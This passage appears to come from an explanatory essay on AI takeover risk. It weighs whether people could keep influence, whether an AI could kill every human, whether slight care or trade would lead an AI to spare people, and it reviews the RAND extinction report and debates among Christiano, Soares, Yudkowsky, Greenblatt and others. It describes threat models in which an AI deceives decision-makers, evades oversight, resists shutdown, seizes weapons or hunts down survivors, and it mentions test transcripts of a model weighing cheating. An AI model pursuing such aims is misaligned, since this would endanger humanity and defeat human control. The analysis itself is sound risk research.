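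### Whether ownership, votes or resistance would protect people

One reason for optimism is that people own the companies that would own the AIs. Money that used to go to workers could go to shareholders instead. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people received only 1% of its output, they would still have ten times what the whole world produces today. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich while losing their influence over the economy, and call this "relative disempowerment".

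This would help people who own shares, but billions of people own little or nothing. A 1% share of income would also buy only around 1% of things whose supply can't grow with the economy, such as land, and farming now uses far more than 1% of land. People that rich might be able to grow their food indoors, but they would still depend on courts and police to protect their property, and on advisers to tell them the truth about it.

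Voters could also tax AI companies, give everyone an income and set land aside for food. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because relying on government payments shifts power from citizens to the government. That is a danger, but governments that could ignore their citizens don't always do so. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and is still one. Feeding everyone would also take a shrinking share of the economy as it grew. Binder estimates that within about a decade of full automation, everyone could have the living standard of a wealthy American, and he expects the main obstacles to be political.

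Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out how people would react. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways for one loss of influence to cause another, but Jedlička says they omit forces that would oppose this, such as protest movements and political conflict. He thinks people might start reacting to advanced AI before it arrives, because they expect it. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise to stop the process, but they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that governments could use AI to predict unrest and shut it down. Much would depend on timing, since a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers. Jedlička also warns that the conflicts he expects could themselves be very destructive.

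People with loyal, highly capable AIs could ask them for help. Such help isn't available in Christiano's scenario, because nobody in it learns to make AIs that really try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think loyal AIs wouldn't be enough, because competition could push each company and country to hand over more control even if they all disliked the result. Competition can similarly lead fishing crews to empty a sea they all depend on, but crews have sometimes agreed on limits, and good advisers would make such agreements easier to reach. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AIs isn't a permanent loss of power while people can still replace the AIs and reverse the arrangement. People with honest superhuman advisers seem very unlikely to let themselves starve, though they might give up more control than they could later take back.

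## Whether every human could be killed

An AI that tried to kill everyone might fail. Eight billion people live across the world, some in places that armies and epidemics rarely reach, and humanity would not be extinct while even one group survived. The AI's chances depend heavily on whether it has already taken over, because people are free to hide and fight back before a takeover, and afterward the AI can take its time.

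### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people seemed too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. The team then tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how an AI might use each of three threats that people often call existential. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived.

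The first threat was nuclear war. A government might give an AI a role in launch decisions, or an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions or seize control of the weapons. Vermeer expects some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The report found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction with nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes it at length.

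A war between Russia and the United States could still kill more than five billion people, according to a model cited in Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* (2025). Another team predicts much less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly, but warns that it would leave people much less able to deal with whatever came next.

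RAND could not rule out that pathogens could cause human extinction, but did not determine whether this was a likely route. Vermeer thinks that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could help spread it around the world. But communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, so the AI would have to reach them in some other way. Meanwhile, the people who kept the AI's power stations running would be dying, so it would need capable robots or willing human helpers, and eventually it would have to manage without the helpers.

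Deliberately heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer doesn't think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and enough of them would leave people nowhere to live. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that AI's role is unclear. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which being scattered gives people little protection, because the heat would reach remote places too.

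Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon conclude that an AI would need all of the following to cause extinction:

1. the aim of causing it
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AIs as of September 2026 still had to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before people could lose control of them. The UK institute's hacking tests that December suggest gaining access may be the easiest of these. AIs that can run without people look much further off, though Cotra and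 Lee disagree about whether they are years or decades away.

The report also says that extinction would be implausible unless someone was trying to cause it. That may be true of the three cases it examines, but they don't include waste heat from industrial expansion, which could kill everyone even if no AI were aiming at extinction.

### How many survivors would be enough

Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99% of people. If N is the world's population and f is the fraction killed, the number of survivors is

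N × (1 − f) = 8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.999999% | 80 |

Humanity would have a much better chance of recovering from a deadly disease if the survivors were grouped together than if they were scattered. If one person in 10,000 were immune, about 800,000 people would survive worldwide, but a city of a million would have only about 100 survivors, and most villages of 1,000 would have none. Many survivors would be alone and might never meet a partner. If the disease instead missed a few islands and valleys where 800,000 people lived, they would still have their families, farms and tools.

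Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Biologists address this question with the minimum viable population, the smallest group likely to last for a given period. Many of them use a rule from 1980 based on the "effective" population, which is usually smaller than the headcount, partly because some individuals have many children and others have none. Under the rule, a group needs an effective population of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and at least 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. *Spatio-Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size*, a study of otters, explains that some researchers want to double both numbers while others think the rule is fine as it is.

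*Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a suggestion to multiply an effective population by five to ten to get a headcount, so an effective population of 500 would mean 2,500 to 5,000 individuals. It also cites an average minimum viable population of 7,316 adults across 102 vertebrate populations.

Estimates for people vary even more. At least 50,000 years ago, people crossed the sea to Sahul, a landmass that joined Australia, New Guinea and Tasmania. *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident* estimates that they needed a founding group of at least about 1,300 to avoid dying out. *Papuan mitochondrial genomes and the settlement of Sahul* gives a modelled range of 1,300 to 1,550.

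Other estimates come from research on spaceships whose crews would live on board for many generations. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a journey of 6,300 years and found that every crew survived if it started with 98 people and followed strict rules about how many children to have and with whom. When the simulation started with only 25 couples and banned all inbreeding, about half of the crews died out. *HERITAGE* (2017) reports that the anthropologist Cameron Smith wanted a crew of 14,000 to 44,000 for a voyage of just five generations, partly so that it could survive a sudden disaster.

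*World ships* (2020) attributes some of the variation to different assumptions about how people live. Small groups in the past often did well because they could move to new land after a local disaster, and if one group died out, others carried on. A ship's crew has nowhere else to go. Pandemic survivors would be more like those small groups, with a whole planet to move around in and empty towns to scavenge from. People in sealed shelters on an overheated Earth would be more like Smith's crew. They would also need enough workers with the right skills to keep the shelter running, a requirement that *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* raises for space colonies and that genetic estimates leave out.

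So 800,000 survivors would be more than enough by any of these estimates, and 8,000 would be enough by most of them, provided they could find each other. A group below the minimum might still last for many generations, because inbreeding harms a population slowly. But the RAND report warns that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, and none of the estimates accounts for an enemy that attacks the survivors again.

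### The argument from dispersal and adaptation

Sceptics emphasised these difficulties in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The results appeared in July 2023, in a report announced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The 169 participants included experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They worked in teams, and each team summarised its members' main arguments. The tournament counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, which is slightly easier to bring about than killing everyone. Most participants still thought AI was unlikely to reduce the population that far by 2100.

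One team called killing all but 5,000 people "incredibly difficult" even for a hostile superintelligence, because finding people would take so many resources. The institute's summary of the AI arguments, written with Rose Hadshar, quotes another team as noting that two million people live in the Sahara. That team also estimated that about 10,000 people live in uncontacted tribes, which need nothing from the rest of civilisation. If even one of those tribes stayed isolated, humanity could survive the worst possible pandemic. Other forecasters expected people to find ingenious ways to stay alive, and several armies to attack an AI while it was still trying to secure its mines, chip plants and robot factories.

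These are good reasons to think that a disaster nobody is directing would leave survivors. If a virus missed an island, for example, nobody would send it there. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats combined, though he notes that some of the worst mass extinctions probably happened because several stresses made each other worse. An AI could combine threats on purpose, and the RAND report accepts that a capable attacker might do so. No single method would then have to kill everyone, because the AI could use another against the survivors.

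Some of the forecasters' arguments are about motive. One team argued that an AI would have little reason to exterminate people living tribal lives in remote parts of Papua New Guinea, just as we wouldn't expect it to exterminate the world's raccoons, because they pose little or no threat to it. This is persuasive if the AI kills only to stop people interfering, but an AI that wanted everyone dead would have a reason to kill them even if they posed no threat. People have done something similar on a small scale. Conservationists spent several years removing every rat from South Georgia, a remote and mountainous island in the South Atlantic where rats had lived for about two centuries.

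Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *The Extinction Tournament*. He thinks people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, and that even the worst pandemic might miss some of them. The tournament's participants gave AI the highest chance of causing extinction, and he suggests this may be because it "can deliberately hunt down survivors".

### An AI that has already won

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. It also argued that conquerors rarely begin by killing everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, the deaths of about 1,150 people, around 0.01% of the Dutch population, were enough to make the country surrender. Once an AI was in control, the group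 says, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

Rotterdam is a weak comparison for the takeover itself. The Dutch had already been fighting a much stronger army for days, so the bombing shows how few deaths it can take to end a war that one side is losing, but not how an AI would gain such an advantage. The argument about timing doesn't depend on the example, though. A disease has to kill people before they can isolate themselves, while an AI that had disarmed everyone could still kill them afterward.

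An invented example shows how much difference time makes. Suppose 100 hidden groups survive a takeover, and the AI has a 10% chance of finding each remaining group in any given year. The expected number still hidden after t years is

100 × 0.9^t.

That leaves about 35 groups after ten years and one after 44. After a century, there is a 99.7% chance that the AI has found them all. If its yearly chance were only 1%, it would take about 460 years to get down to one group, and people could start new groups in the meantime. So hiding could work against a careless search, but a superintelligence searching seriously would have satellites, robots and no deadline. The survivors would have to stay hidden while growing or catching enough food to live.

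The AI could also make the planet uninhabitable instead of searching for survivors. RAND's third case shows this is possible in principle, and an AI in charge of the world's industry would no longer have to hide its actions. Some people might last for a while in sealed shelters, but they would eventually need spare parts for their machines, and the AI would control the factories that make them.

One commenter on the reply agreed with the Observatory that RAND had probably overestimated how much further robots need to develop. But the commenter also argued that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that might kill everyone, that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should describe a strategy an AI could use. These are fair objections to the claim that a superintelligence would invent something nobody has thought of. Such an invention is possible,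 but the claim is very hard to test. The objections matter less to the argument about time, because an AI with complete control wouldn't need new inventions.

The reply removes RAND's assumption that the AI must kill everyone while people can still resist. It also makes two of the four requirements easy to meet, since an AI that rules the world already controls the key physical systems and has little need to deceive anyone. For the other two, the AI must still be able to run without people, and it must either want them dead or not care that its industry is killing them.

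The reply depends on three large assumptions in place of RAND's: that a takeover succeeds and lasts, that the AI keeps its aim for the decades a search might take, and that no other AI is both willing and able to protect people. If they hold, the difficulty of killing everyone is a poor reason to expect survivors, though still a good reason to doubt that an AI could do it in a single attack.

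## Whether an AI that cared slightly about people would spare them

After a successful takeover, people could no longer force an AI to keep them alive. But keeping them alive would take so few of its resources that the AI might do it for a very weak reason. Paul Christiano argued this in a 2023 written exchange with Nate Soares. He thinks an AI willing to use a trillionth of its resources to help whatever weaker beings exist could be enough to save humanity, and that an AI trained to imitate people and treat them well might easily care that much.

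Slight care is a weak preference that the people who already exist survive. Christiano called it "kindness", but Soares thought that word had too many other connotations and used "pseudokindness" instead. Christiano thinks a takeover might well kill billions of people even if the AI cared slightly, for example in a war or because the AI had other strong wishes about humans. He only thinks an AI is unlikely to be so indifferent that it would kill everyone for a trivial gain.

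### What it would cost to keep people alive

For an AI, the main drawback of sparing people would probably be the delay. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. Christiano also thought that leaving Earth habitable would delay an AI by about a month. The Moon, Mercury and the asteroids have weak gravity and almost no air, so an AI could launch material from them much faster than from Earth.

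A delay costs so little because the AI stands to gain so much. As a rough calculation, the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. An AI willing to give up a share *k* of its resources for people would then accept a delay of about

*k* × 5 billion years.

| Share the AI would give up | Delay it would accept |
|---|---|
| a trillionth | 2 days |
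| a billionth | 5 years |
| a millionth | 5,000 years |

This assumes a patient AI that values ten times the resources ten times as much. On these numbers, a month's delay loses about 17 trillionths of the resources, so a billionth is plenty but a trillionth is not quite enough.

An AI that cared only that much would need a way to keep people alive with fewer resources. Greenblatt suggests it could let the oceans boil and keep people in shelters. It could use even less by scanning their brains and running them as uploads, which he thinks might take about a trillionth of its resources or less. Christiano similarly accepted that with a trillionth of the AI's resources, it mattered whether people survived only as stored copies, but with a billionth, he didn't think they had to die at all.

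Shelters would use little energy by an AI's standards. Eight billion human bodies run on about 0.8 terawatts, and growing their food under lamps might take a hundred times as much. That would be about four times the energy the world uses today, but only a fifth of a trillionth of what the sun gives off.

### The sunlight argument

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay about sunlight is the best-known reply to people who find these numbers reassuring. He mainly argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth just because it would lose little by doing so, any more than Bernard Arnault would give $77 of his $170 billion to a particular stranger.

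An AI that scattered its resources at random would also be unlikely to spare humans. If Arnault gave $77 to one random cause after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them. There are far more things than that to spend $77 on, so any particular cause would probably get nothing.

The argument works against the claim that abundance alone would lead an AI to spare people, and Yudkowsky says it refutes only that claim. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky writes that whether he would depends almost entirely on his wanting to. When Notre-Dame burned in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild it, more than a thousandth of the fortune in Yudkowsky's example. An AI with some fondness for any living thing on Earth that needs sunlight would have a reason to let the light through.

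Yudkowsky adds that if developers could give an AI this fondness, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, since a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth could keep everyone alive. He doesn't believe they can, for reasons separate from the sunlight argument. That argument doesn't refute Christiano's claim, because Christiano never said that an indifferent AI would spare anyone.

### Whether an AI would care at all

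Christiano's main evidence is that people care about weaker creatures. He thinks humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on what such creatures want. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth is a little over $100 million, and the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals alone spends more than that. People kill tens of billions of farm animals a year for meat, but Christiano claims only that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He finds it odd to be confident that AIs will care a million times less than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

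He also argues that if an AI ends up wanting many unrelated things, as people do, there are many chances for one of those desires to be kind. Training would hardly push against such a weak preference, because the preference would almost never change what the AI did.

Soares had already claimed, in his 2023 essay on why an AI would kill people, that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem. The care has to last after the AI becomes far more capable and has thought hard about what it wants. In another essay he gave several reasons why training might not produce it:

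- Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but other traits could have done the same job, such as a reputation for honesty. An AI might learn one of those instead.
- Human kindness is full of details, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating make people angry. A different mind would probably fill in the details differently, and the result might not be recognisably kind.
- People may feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, so imagining someone's pain hurts a little. An AI may have nothing in it that works like human pain.
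- An AI might notice that it is kind when it deals with particular people but ruthless when it thinks about strategy in general. It could resolve the conflict by getting rid of the kindness.

Yudkowsky has his own list of the accidents that made people kind, including the need to trade favours and the influence of religion. Christiano thinks such lists weaken the case that humans are unusually kind. If ten separate things each made humans a bit kinder, other minds will probably have some helpful quirks too, and the effects of many small causes tend to average out. A single rare cause would be a better reason to think humans exceptional. AIs also have a push towards kindness that early humans lacked, since developers train them to imitate people who are often kind and to behave well towards users.

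Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's points compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, and it might have removed much of their kindness if it had kept selecting as they got smarter. Developers, by contrast, keep training AIs as they get smarter. Christiano accepts that an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually lose it. He doubts that kindness is such a handicap in ordinary training, though it might be in training for war or ruthless business competition.

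Soares's list gives good reasons to expect an AI's motives to differ from ours. It doesn't justify near-certainty that the AI would have no concern at all for people, because nobody knows how many kinds of mind would have some. Christiano's evidence is also thin, since his only example is humans, a social species that raises helpless children.

Language models, which learn human concepts early in training, provide some newer evidence. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith contrasted them with early humans, who had no concept of genes, so natural selection couldn't make them care directly about passing their genes on. Carlsmith also showed how strange these models can be, using transcripts from tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model deciding whether to cheat repeated phrases such as "they parted disclaimed marinade" in its reasoning. Carlsmith said it was unclear what to make of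 this, but that it could give the impression of an alien mind that might betray you.

Kind behaviour in chatbots makes it more plausible that an AI would care slightly about people than it was when Soares and Christiano had their exchange. It is weaker evidence about an AI that has taken over the world, since that AI has already done something most kind people would refuse to do. A reader of Greenblatt's notes similarly argued that if developers knew how to make an AI care about people for their own sake, there would probably have been no takeover. The reader put the chance of slight care coming from training at about 1%.

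That estimate seems too low. As Christiano points out, people evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone designing them to be, so an AI could come to care about people even if its developers failed at most of what they attempted. Some people who seized power illegally also left most of their subjects alive, partly because they had nothing against them.

### Whether it would care in the right way

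Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument is that most ways of caring about people would not help them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that has "free people getting what they want" as one of its billions of preferences. It might grant every wish that fits a small budget, including, eventually, a wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all living things as people, and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous animals.

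The AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who love nature would still like to change parts of it, such as parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that liked having humans around might likewise want to change us.

Christiano thought this misrepresented how caring normally works. If people tried to help a weaker species and it hated the help, most would try something else. They wouldn't need a complete theory of what the species would want after ideal reflection, because they could ask it whether it wanted to be killed.

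Soares answered that the harm might come gradually. The weaker creatures might agree to each change and end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers with a foolish philosophy who suddenly get the power to commit to it for life. But after the exchange he gave somewhat more weight to the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them in some direction it liked, instead of killing them.

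This concession is important for the question of human extinction. Most of the supplement's examples are meant to show that slight care wouldn't give people a wonderful future, and they do that well. But people who are held to old values or granted too many wishes are still alive, at least for a while. An AI has to understand people much better to make them flourish than to avoid killing them. The worst changes an AI might make to people are harder to classify, since Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI rewires them into someone extremely different without their consent.

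A more basic problem is that an AI that cares slightly about people might not give them even a small share of its resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes raised this in *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of ..."*. Suppose an AI gets 1 unit of value from each tonne of matter it uses for happy people and 1,000 units from each tonne it turns into something else. It likes happy people, but it will never spend a tonne on them, because every tonne gives it more value elsewhere.

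The result changes if the AI minds the deaths of people who already exist. The reader who gave training a 1% chance described an AI that loses 1 unit whenever it kills a living human and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use. Killing all eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. It would give up the solar system to avoid that, and it would still have almost all of the Milky Way's hundred billion or more stars. But it would have no reason to give people anything beyond what they needed to stay alive.

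In a 2024 essay about AIs with values unlike ours, Carlsmith distinguishes being nice, which means giving some weight to what others want because they want it, from liking a certain kind of thing and wanting more of it. With enough power, a strict utilitarian who wanted as much pleasure as possible might replace every human with something that produced more pleasure from the same atoms. A nice person who woke up among peaceful aliens devoted to making paperclips would mostly leave them alone, even if they were wasting their planet.

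Greenblatt thinks this sort of kindness is "pretty natural", though not guaranteed. He observes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Yudkowsky thinks such kindness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that niceness is a narrow target and has to be almost exactly right if a superintelligence pursues it hard. But he also wonders whether human niceness is less of an accident than Yudkowsky believes.

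### Whether kindness would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, can imagine an AI that cares about people while it is roughly as capable as they are, but he doesn't expect this to last once it becomes superintelligent and starts to think in new concepts. "Caring about what existing people want" depends on ideas such as "existing" and "want" that seem clear now but might look confused to a much wiser mind. The AI might decide, for example, that real kindness means giving no special treatment to people alive today when it could create better beings in their place.

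Habryka compares this to how people now think about gods. Someone from an ancient society might be shocked that modern people do nothing for the spirits that make crops grow. Modern people do nothing because they no longer believe the spirits exist, not because they have become cruel. Habryka suspects he would also stop giving special weight to existing beings if he thought about it for long enough.

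Christiano replied that this is a prediction about what humans would do with enough time to think, and he doesn't believe they would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Another participant pointed out that an AI would have some control over its own reflection. If it cared about people at the start and could see that a certain way of improving itself would lead to their deaths, it would have a reason to choose a different way.

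This is a good reply as long as the AI can foresee where its thinking will lead, but Habryka's worry is mostly about changes it couldn't foresee. The comparison with gods also has a weakness, because spirits turned out not to exist, whereas people would still be there and would still object to dying. Concluding that their objections didn't matter would be a much bigger step than noticing that the word "want" is vague. If the AI cared at all, it could also use a very small share of its resources to keep people alive while it worked through these philosophical questions.

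### When slight care would not be enough

Slight care offers almost no protection during the takeover itself. Let *k* again be the share of its resources that an AI would give up to keep people alive, and suppose that killing them would raise its chance of winning by an amount *d*. An AI that stands to gain everything by winning would kill them if

*d* > *k*.

If *k* is a billionth, an AI would kill everyone to improve its chances by one part in a hundred million. Greenblatt therefore thinks slight care would do little to prevent deaths from a struggle for power. He expects that an AI would have to care a lot about people, with human survival among its main aims, to make those deaths much less likely.

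After the takeover, an impatient AI might still decide that sparing people would delay it too much. If everything were worth 1% less to it for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of that value. To accept that loss, it would need to care about people more than a million times as much as an AI that was willing to keep them only as the uploads that use the fewest resources. Christiano suggests that even an impatient AI could freeze people and revive them later. If the freezing were quick, the AI might not need to care about them nearly as much.

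Competition similarly increases how much an AI would give up by sparing people. A month's pause that would set a lone AI back by a few trillionths could leave an AI in a race permanently about 6% smaller than its rivals, if they kept doubling every year. If all of the AIs cared slightly, they would have good reason to agree to protect Earth, since each would lose almost nothing if the others paused too. If only one cared, it might have to choose between saving people and keeping up. Competition could also act more slowly, as AIs design their own successors over many generations. Concern for people doesn't help an AI expand, so it could disappear over those generations unless the earlier AIs took care to pass it on.

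An AI might also have preferences about people that are stronger than its wish for them to live. A commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of kindness couldn't also have an equally small desire to watch its enemies suffer. Christiano agreed that an AI could want things for humans that humans would hate, though he thought training gave AIs much less reason to develop spite than evolution gave people.

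An AI that cared slightly about people and could easily spare them might still neglect to do so. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never handle very small priorities well when these are unconnected to their other work. For example, most people would pay a penny to save a particular beetle, but nobody has set up a system to collect the pennies. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial programme would be better able to handle such priorities, and that this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely.

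Finally, an AI might satisfy its preference without keeping anyone alive in the usual sense. It could store scans of people's brains and destroy their bodies. Soares says that most people he meets would call that death, even if the AI ran the scans later. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's odds expected the AI to create crude simulated humans that would tell it around the clock that it was doing amazing work.

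*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) describes a gentler version of the same problem. It assumes that AI progresses smoothly and that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, but that nobody has fully solved alignment. Its guess is still that most biological humans would die 10 to 80 years later, possibly without any AI deciding to kill them. Some might move into computers without clearly having agreed to it, or have to give up their humanity much faster than they would like.

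Greenblatt roughly estimates how likely such motives are to prevent deaths from industrial expansion. He gives about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would fail for reasons such as impatience, competition or neglect. That gives 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also gives about a 30% chance to a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of these problems. The 85% includes cases where the AI doesn't care about people itself but spares them because someone else would reward it, so the estimate would be lower if such rewards are doubtful.

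## Whether trade would give an AI reason to keep people alive

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if it gained something by doing so. People could offer it their work in exchange, as they do with each other. Someone else, such as an alien civilisation that the AI met later, might also reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt counts the hope of such rewards among the small motives that might save people.

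### Comparative advantage and the horses

According to the law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky explains this with two invented countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
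| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 buns and 30 hotdogs, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, both countries still end up with 30 buns and 30 hotdogs. Freedonia now works only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45, even though Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

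The law doesn't show that a superintelligence (Freedonia) would keep humanity (Sylvania) alive, because it only compares trading with leaving each other alone. Freedonia could also rob Sylvania. Suppose the hours are hours of kitchen time, and Freedonia can produce as many cooks as it likes, as an AI can copy itself. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. Seizing Sylvania's kitchens gives it 50 more, enough for its own cooks to make nearly twice the food it needs. Unless the seizure is difficult, Freedonia does much better by taking the kitchens and getting rid of the Sylvanian cooks. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land could be worth more to them than the trade.

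The law of comparative advantage also assumes that workers go on existing whatever they earn. It implies that there is some wage at which a worker is worth hiring, but that wage may not buy enough food to live on. After the car arrived, horses could still do some work, but it was often worth less than their hay. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. Soares points out that some of the horses still around are there because people like them. If an AI kept people alive for a similar reason, it would be out of concern for them, not because of trade.

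Unlike horses, people own land and vote on what happens to them. These rights might protect them even if nobody's work was worth much, but not after a takeover.

Soares makes a similar argument about cows in the 2023 essay on why an AI would kill people. People keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same materials into something more useful, and herds may shrink if people learn to grow meat in laboratories. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into better trading partners, or into a machine that requires no payment.

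An AI would have little reason to kill people for their atoms, since bodies are mostly water and carbon, which are plentiful elsewhere. The land that feeds people matters more. By a rough calculation, 1,000 square metres of good cropland can feed one person, whose body runs on about 100 watts, while a solar farm of that size would supply around 10,000 watts. To be worth the land, a person would have to be more useful to the AI than whatever it could run on a hundred times as much power. Some people might be worth it today, when 10,000 watts runs about one server with eight AI chips, but as chips improve, the same power will run more capable AI.

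### Thompson's game of trade and theft

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a superintelligence with no concern for people would often have reason not to take everything they have. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can leave the theft unpunished or punish it at some loss to themselves, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity.

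Let S be the AI's payoff from stealing without punishment, E its payoff from trading, and −P its payoff from stealing and being punished, with

S > E > −P.

After a theft, people lose H if they do nothing and C if they punish the AI, so they will punish it only if C is smaller than H. The AI can foresee this. If C is smaller, the AI would get E from trading and −P from stealing, so it trades. If C is larger, it would get S from stealing, which is more than E, so it steals. For instance, if S is 10, E is 6, −P is −5 and a theft would lose people 4, the AI trades when punishing it would lose them 2 and steals when punishing it would lose them 8.

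Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong for people to punish, but other AIs of equal strength rule neighbouring territories. If one AI takes everything, some people move to a rival, taking their ability to produce zinc with them. A patient AI therefore takes only part of what people make, so that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". This market would fail if the AIs agreed not to compete for people, much as the American and Chinese AIs make a deal in *AI 2027*.

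The next case is a single AI that rules everyone, so that nobody can leave. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, that a secure ruler has a stake in how much his subjects produce. If he takes everything this year, they have little reason to produce much next year. Let T be what the AI gets each year from a moderate tax. S is now what it gets in the first year by taking everything, and s is the smaller amount it gets each year after that. δ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience: at 0.9, it values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now. Taxing people forever is worth

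T / (1 − δ),

while taking everything is worth

S + δ × s / (1 − δ).

The AI therefore prefers taxation when

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI then taxes people if δ × 90 is at least 60, which means δ must be at least two-thirds. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 to the AI and taking everything is worth 190. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110.

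Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it doesn't age and can keep backups of itself. Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, since such AIs would have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that if a short-sighted AI became powerful anyway, it would have more reason to loot than a patient one.

In the worst case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on, and the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. It may then do better by paying in advance. Suppose trade is worth E to the AI when the zinc arrives, and ignoring people is worth I now. If the AI multiplies the value of delayed payoffs by β, a number between 0 and 1, it pays when β × E is at least I. With E at 50 and I at 30, β has to be at least 0.6. People keep the bargain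 because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. Thompson adapted this argument from a model of how people traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

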